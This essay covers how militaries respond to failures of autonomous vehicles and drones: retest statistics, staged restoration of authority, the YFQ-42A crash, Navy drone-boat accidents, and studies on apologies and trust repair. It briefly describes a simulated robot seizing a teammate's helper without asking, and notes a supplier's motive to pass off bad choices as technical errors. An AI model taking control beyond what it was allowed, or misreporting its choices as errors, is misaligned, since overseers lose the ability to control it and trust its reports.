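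Testers need far fewer trials to confirm a repair when they know what caused the failure. Suppose the vehicle used to fail on one trip in 200. If engineers change the code on a guess and then run 20 clean trips, they learn almost nothing, because an unrepaired vehicle would get through 20 trips without failing 90% of the time. They would need about 600 clean trips to be reasonably confident that the change worked. But if they discover that still water hides the ditch's edge from the sensor, and can reproduce the failure in half of their attempts, then ten clean attempts are strong evidence. An unrepaired vehicle would get through ten such attempts only about once in 1,000 times. The testers still have to repeat some of the original trials in case the change broke something else.

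The last step might begin with a remote driver in control. The vehicle could then drive itself on mapped roads while empty, later carry patients there, and finally leave the road again. The evidence for each stage should match the harm a failure could do. Sixty clean trips, which rule out failure rates above 5%, may be enough while the vehicle is empty and somebody can stop it, but not when it carries a patient at night. The commander should decide in advance what would send the vehicle back a stage. A machine may reduce its own authority, as with Arkin's adaptor, but only people should restore it.

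### Who decides on the remedy

The right remedy depends on whether the machine could not do the task, pursued the wrong priority or may have broken the law:

| Failure | Example | Remedy | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | The vehicle does not detect a flooded ditch | Repair and retest, or keep it off such tracks | Testers independent of the supplier clear it; the commander decides whether to use it |
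| Priorities | The vehicle takes a slow, hidden road while the patient bleeds | A different weight or default | The commander, within the reviewed range; designers and reviewers beyond it |
| Possible breach of law | The vehicle collects a lightly wounded soldier and leaves a dying enemy | An investigation, then new constraints or orders and a fresh legal review | Investigators outside the unit, then a higher commander with legal advice |

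The wrong remedy wastes time and can hide the problem. If engineers treat the slow road as a technical fault, they will find nothing wrong with the vehicle and return it unchanged. If a commander responds to the ditch by raising the weight on smooth roads, the vehicle may avoid that track for a while, but it still won't be able to detect the next ditch.

A possible breach of law needs the most separation between the people involved. Article 87 of Additional Protocol I requires commanders to report breaches to the competent authorities. The officer who sent the vehicle should not decide whether it broke the law, and engineers should not repair the software until investigators have a copy of it. An event can belong in two rows, for example if the vehicle left the dying enemy because a sensor failed to detect him. When the category is unclear, the unit should treat the event as a possible breach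 until a legal adviser rules that out, because lost evidence can't be recovered.

### The YFQ-42A and the Navy's drone boats

The response to a crash in 2026 illustrates much of this procedure, though the aircraft was still being tested and had not entered service. The YFQ-42A is a jet drone that General Atomics is developing to fly alongside the US Air Force's crewed fighters. On 6 April, one crashed after taking off from the company's airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt. That day, General Atomics announced in its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026) that it was pausing flight tests, and it declined to speculate about the cause.

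General Atomics and the Air Force investigated the crash together while ground tests continued, according to Defense One's *General Atomics resumes drone-wingman flights after mishap* (2026). They found that the autopilot had miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*. The company changed the software. Technical authorities then endorsed the changes and cleared the aircraft to fly, Defence Industry Europe's *General Atomics YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft returns to flight testing* reports. Flights resumed on 20 May, just over six weeks after the crash.

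The restriction was immediate, the investigators identified a specific cause, and the clearance did not depend on the company alone. Colonel Timothy Helfrich of the Air Force told Breaking Defense that the response vindicated the policy of accepting risk in testing instead of in operations. His point is fair for a crash in an empty desert, but it holds only if the tests before fielding are varied enough to expose faults that would otherwise appear in combat.

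This fault in particular requires varied tests because the aircraft's modular design lets the Air Force quickly fit different equipment, and each change may affect its weight and balance. A few successful flights with one load would be weak evidence about the others. A commander who later receives the aircraft should ask which loads the testers tried with the corrected software.

The US Navy's tests of drone boats off California in 2025 led to two accidents. In the first, a support boat was towing an autonomous vessel when the vessel suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat, throwing its captain into the water. Weeks later, in July, another autonomous boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix the software, a second drone boat hit the stalled one and vaulted over its deck (The Japan Times, 2025). A source told Reuters that both incidents involved software failures and human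 error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and external autonomy software, according to StratNews Global.

Before the collision, people began looking for the fault while another boat was still moving nearby. Stopping every boat in the group first would have taken a few minutes. The towing accident suggests a similar precaution, disabling the engine before a tow, since a vessel under tow doesn't need it. After the collision, the Pentagon unit that had acquired the technology indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, one of the software suppliers, Taiwan News reported. A pause protects people from another failure, but the fault still needs to be corrected before the boats return to service.

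### Apologies and stated uncertainty

The procedure repairs the machine after an error. Researchers have also tested whether the machine's messages can restore people's trust, and soldiers responded somewhat differently from civilians.

In *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams*, Kox, Siegling and Kerstholt (2022) ran the same online experiment with 64 civilians and 65 military personnel. Participants watched first-person videos of two house searches, each with a different drone that flew ahead and gave advice. Only one drone included how certain it was, such as 70%. On the second floor of each house, the drone wrongly reported that the way was clear, and the viewer came upon either a thief or a smoking bomb that failed to explode. For half of the participants, the drone then explained that a camera had failed and added, "I am sorry this put you in danger."

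Both groups trusted the drone more when it stated its uncertainty as a percentage. On a scale from 1 to 6, average trust among civilians was 3.62 with the percentages and 3.36 without them. Among military participants, it was 3.54 and 3.35. Civilians' trust also fell less after the error when the drone gave percentages. This is reasonable, because advice that is 70% certain should be wrong three times in ten. But the percentages help people calibrate their trust only if they are accurate, so testers should check that advice given with 70% certainty is correct about 70% of the time.

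The apology had a clear effect on civilians, whose trust rose by 0.80 points after it, compared with 0.34 for those who heard nothing. It made no significant difference to the military participants. Some of them later told the researchers that soldiers do say "I was wrong" or "I misjudged the situation", but that "I am sorry" is unusual. Kox and colleagues analysed the two groups separately, so the result does not prove that soldiers and civilians differ, but it is a good reason to test a machine's wording on the people who will hear it.

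### Errors and choices

In another experiment, the machine's explanation changed which part of people's trust recovered. In *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (2025), Kox, Hennekens and colleagues had 44 students carry out two simulated reconnaissance missions behind a guide that could detect explosives. The guide was a soldier for half of the students and a four-legged robot for the others. Partway through each mission, an explosive went off a few metres ahead without hurting anyone.

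In one mission, the guide explained this as an error: its sensor had been too weak to detect the explosive. In the other, it explained that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. The students rated the guide's ability, its benevolence (whether it acted in their interest) and its integrity on a scale from 1 to 5:

| Explanation | Rating | Before the explosion | After it | After the explanation |
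|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

After the error explanation, all three ratings recovered significantly, though ability stayed well below its starting level. After the choice explanation, only ability recovered, and benevolence fell further. It made no difference whether the guide was a human or a robot.

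The drop in perceived benevolence after the choice explanation may be good calibration, because the students had learned that their guide would risk their safety to save time. That is useful to know before following it again. An apology would not help, because the commander has to decide whether that priority was right, and either change it or tell the soldiers why it stays.

The recovery in ratings of the guide's ability after the error explanation is harder to justify. Students rated the guide as more capable after hearing that the sensor was too weak, even though nobody had replaced it. Some of the rise may have come from walking on for a while without another explosion, because every student received one of the two explanations and there was no group without one for comparison. Kox and colleagues also found that some students blamed the sensor rather than the guide, even when the guide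 was a robot and the sensor was part of it.

These results give a supplier a motive to describe every bad choice as a technical error. The machine's explanation should therefore come from the record of what it did, and investigators should be able to check the explanation against that record.

### Repeated failures and surrendered authority

Any effect of a robot's apology may wear off. Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert had 240 people work with a robot that made mistakes, and compared its apologies, denials, explanations and promises, according to Innovation Toronto. Robert told the University of Michigan that after three violations and three repairs, trust could not be fully restored. Esterwood advised that a robot should master a task before it tries to regain trust. Otherwise people may never give it the chance to show that it has improved.

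A machine could also offer to give up some authority, which should be more convincing than a promise alone. Kroon (2025), in *Put Words into Action*, a master's thesis at Delft, tested this with 30 people in a simulated search and rescue. Each worked with two robots, one of which helped on request. After about four minutes, the other robot took control of the helper without asking, then promised to do better. For half of the participants, it also began to recommend actions instead of announcing them, and offered a button that would stop it from using the helper.

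Trust kept falling in both groups. In the group given only the promise, it fell from 66 before the violation to 60 after it and 59 at the end. In the group given both the promise and the surrender of authority, it fell from 64 to 62 to 55. The difference between the groups was not significant. Kroon suggests the button may have reminded people of what the robot had done.

The experiment was a weak test of the idea. Trust in the second group had hardly fallen when the repair began, so there was little to restore. The simulation also became so slow that several participants complained about the robots' speed. Cutting a robot's authority can be worthwhile even if it doesn't raise trust. Nine of the 15 people who had the button used it, which removed a power they didn't want the robot to have.

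### Training people to expect errors

Trust may need less repair if users know beforehand that the machine will fail. Johnson, Demir and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Training on Human–Autonomy Team Communications and Trust Calibration*, trained 30 teams to photograph ground targets with a simulated drone. Each team had two participants and a pilot they thought was a computer program but was really a researcher in another room. During five missions, the pilot sometimes misunderstood messages or flew to the wrong place, and some equipment also failed.

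Ten teams received calibration training. The trainers told them that the pilot was still in development and made mistakes, and had them resend a message when it failed to respond. Ten other teams trained with a pilot who asked for missing information after 20 seconds instead of 60, which was meant to teach them to share information sooner. The last ten received only basic training.

After the fifth mission, the teams with calibration training agreed more strongly than the others with the statement "I trusted the pilot", but scores on a longer questionnaire did not differ significantly. The teams that had practised sharing information overcame more of the pilot's failures than teams with basic training, but the teams with calibration training did not.

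Trust can be stable without being calibrated. If people trust a pilot as much after repeated failures as they did before, they may have expected the failures, or they may have stopped paying attention to them. The performance results suggest that crews need to practise responding to errors as well as being warned about them. During training, an instructor could make the evacuation vehicle misread a road sign and time how long the crew takes to notice and take over.

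### When repairing trust is wrong

If an apology restores trust but the fault is not corrected, the next error is more dangerous. Suppose the vehicle has a fault on five trips in 100, and a crew member who checks the route catches four faults out of five. After the accident in the ditch, the crew checks half of the trips, so about three faults per 100 trips get through. The vehicle then issues an apology that restores so much trust that the crew checks only one trip in ten. The number of faults that get through rises to 4.6 per 100 trips, although the vehicle has not changed. The crew may also start using it at night again, when a fault does more harm.

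Repairing trust is appropriate when people trust the machine less than its reliability warrants. This may happen after a fault has actually been fixed, or when the cause lay outside the machine, such as a map that headquarters had failed to update. In these cases, the most useful way to repair trust is to provide evidence of what caused the failure, what has changed, and how many trials the machine has completed since.

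Immediately after an error, the machine should report what happened and which functions it has lost, because the crew needs both facts to stay safe. A promise that the error won't happen again should wait until after the retest and come from a person who is responsible for keeping it. If engineers have not found the cause, the commander should tell the crew that the fault may return and that the vehicle will have a remote driver until the cause is found.
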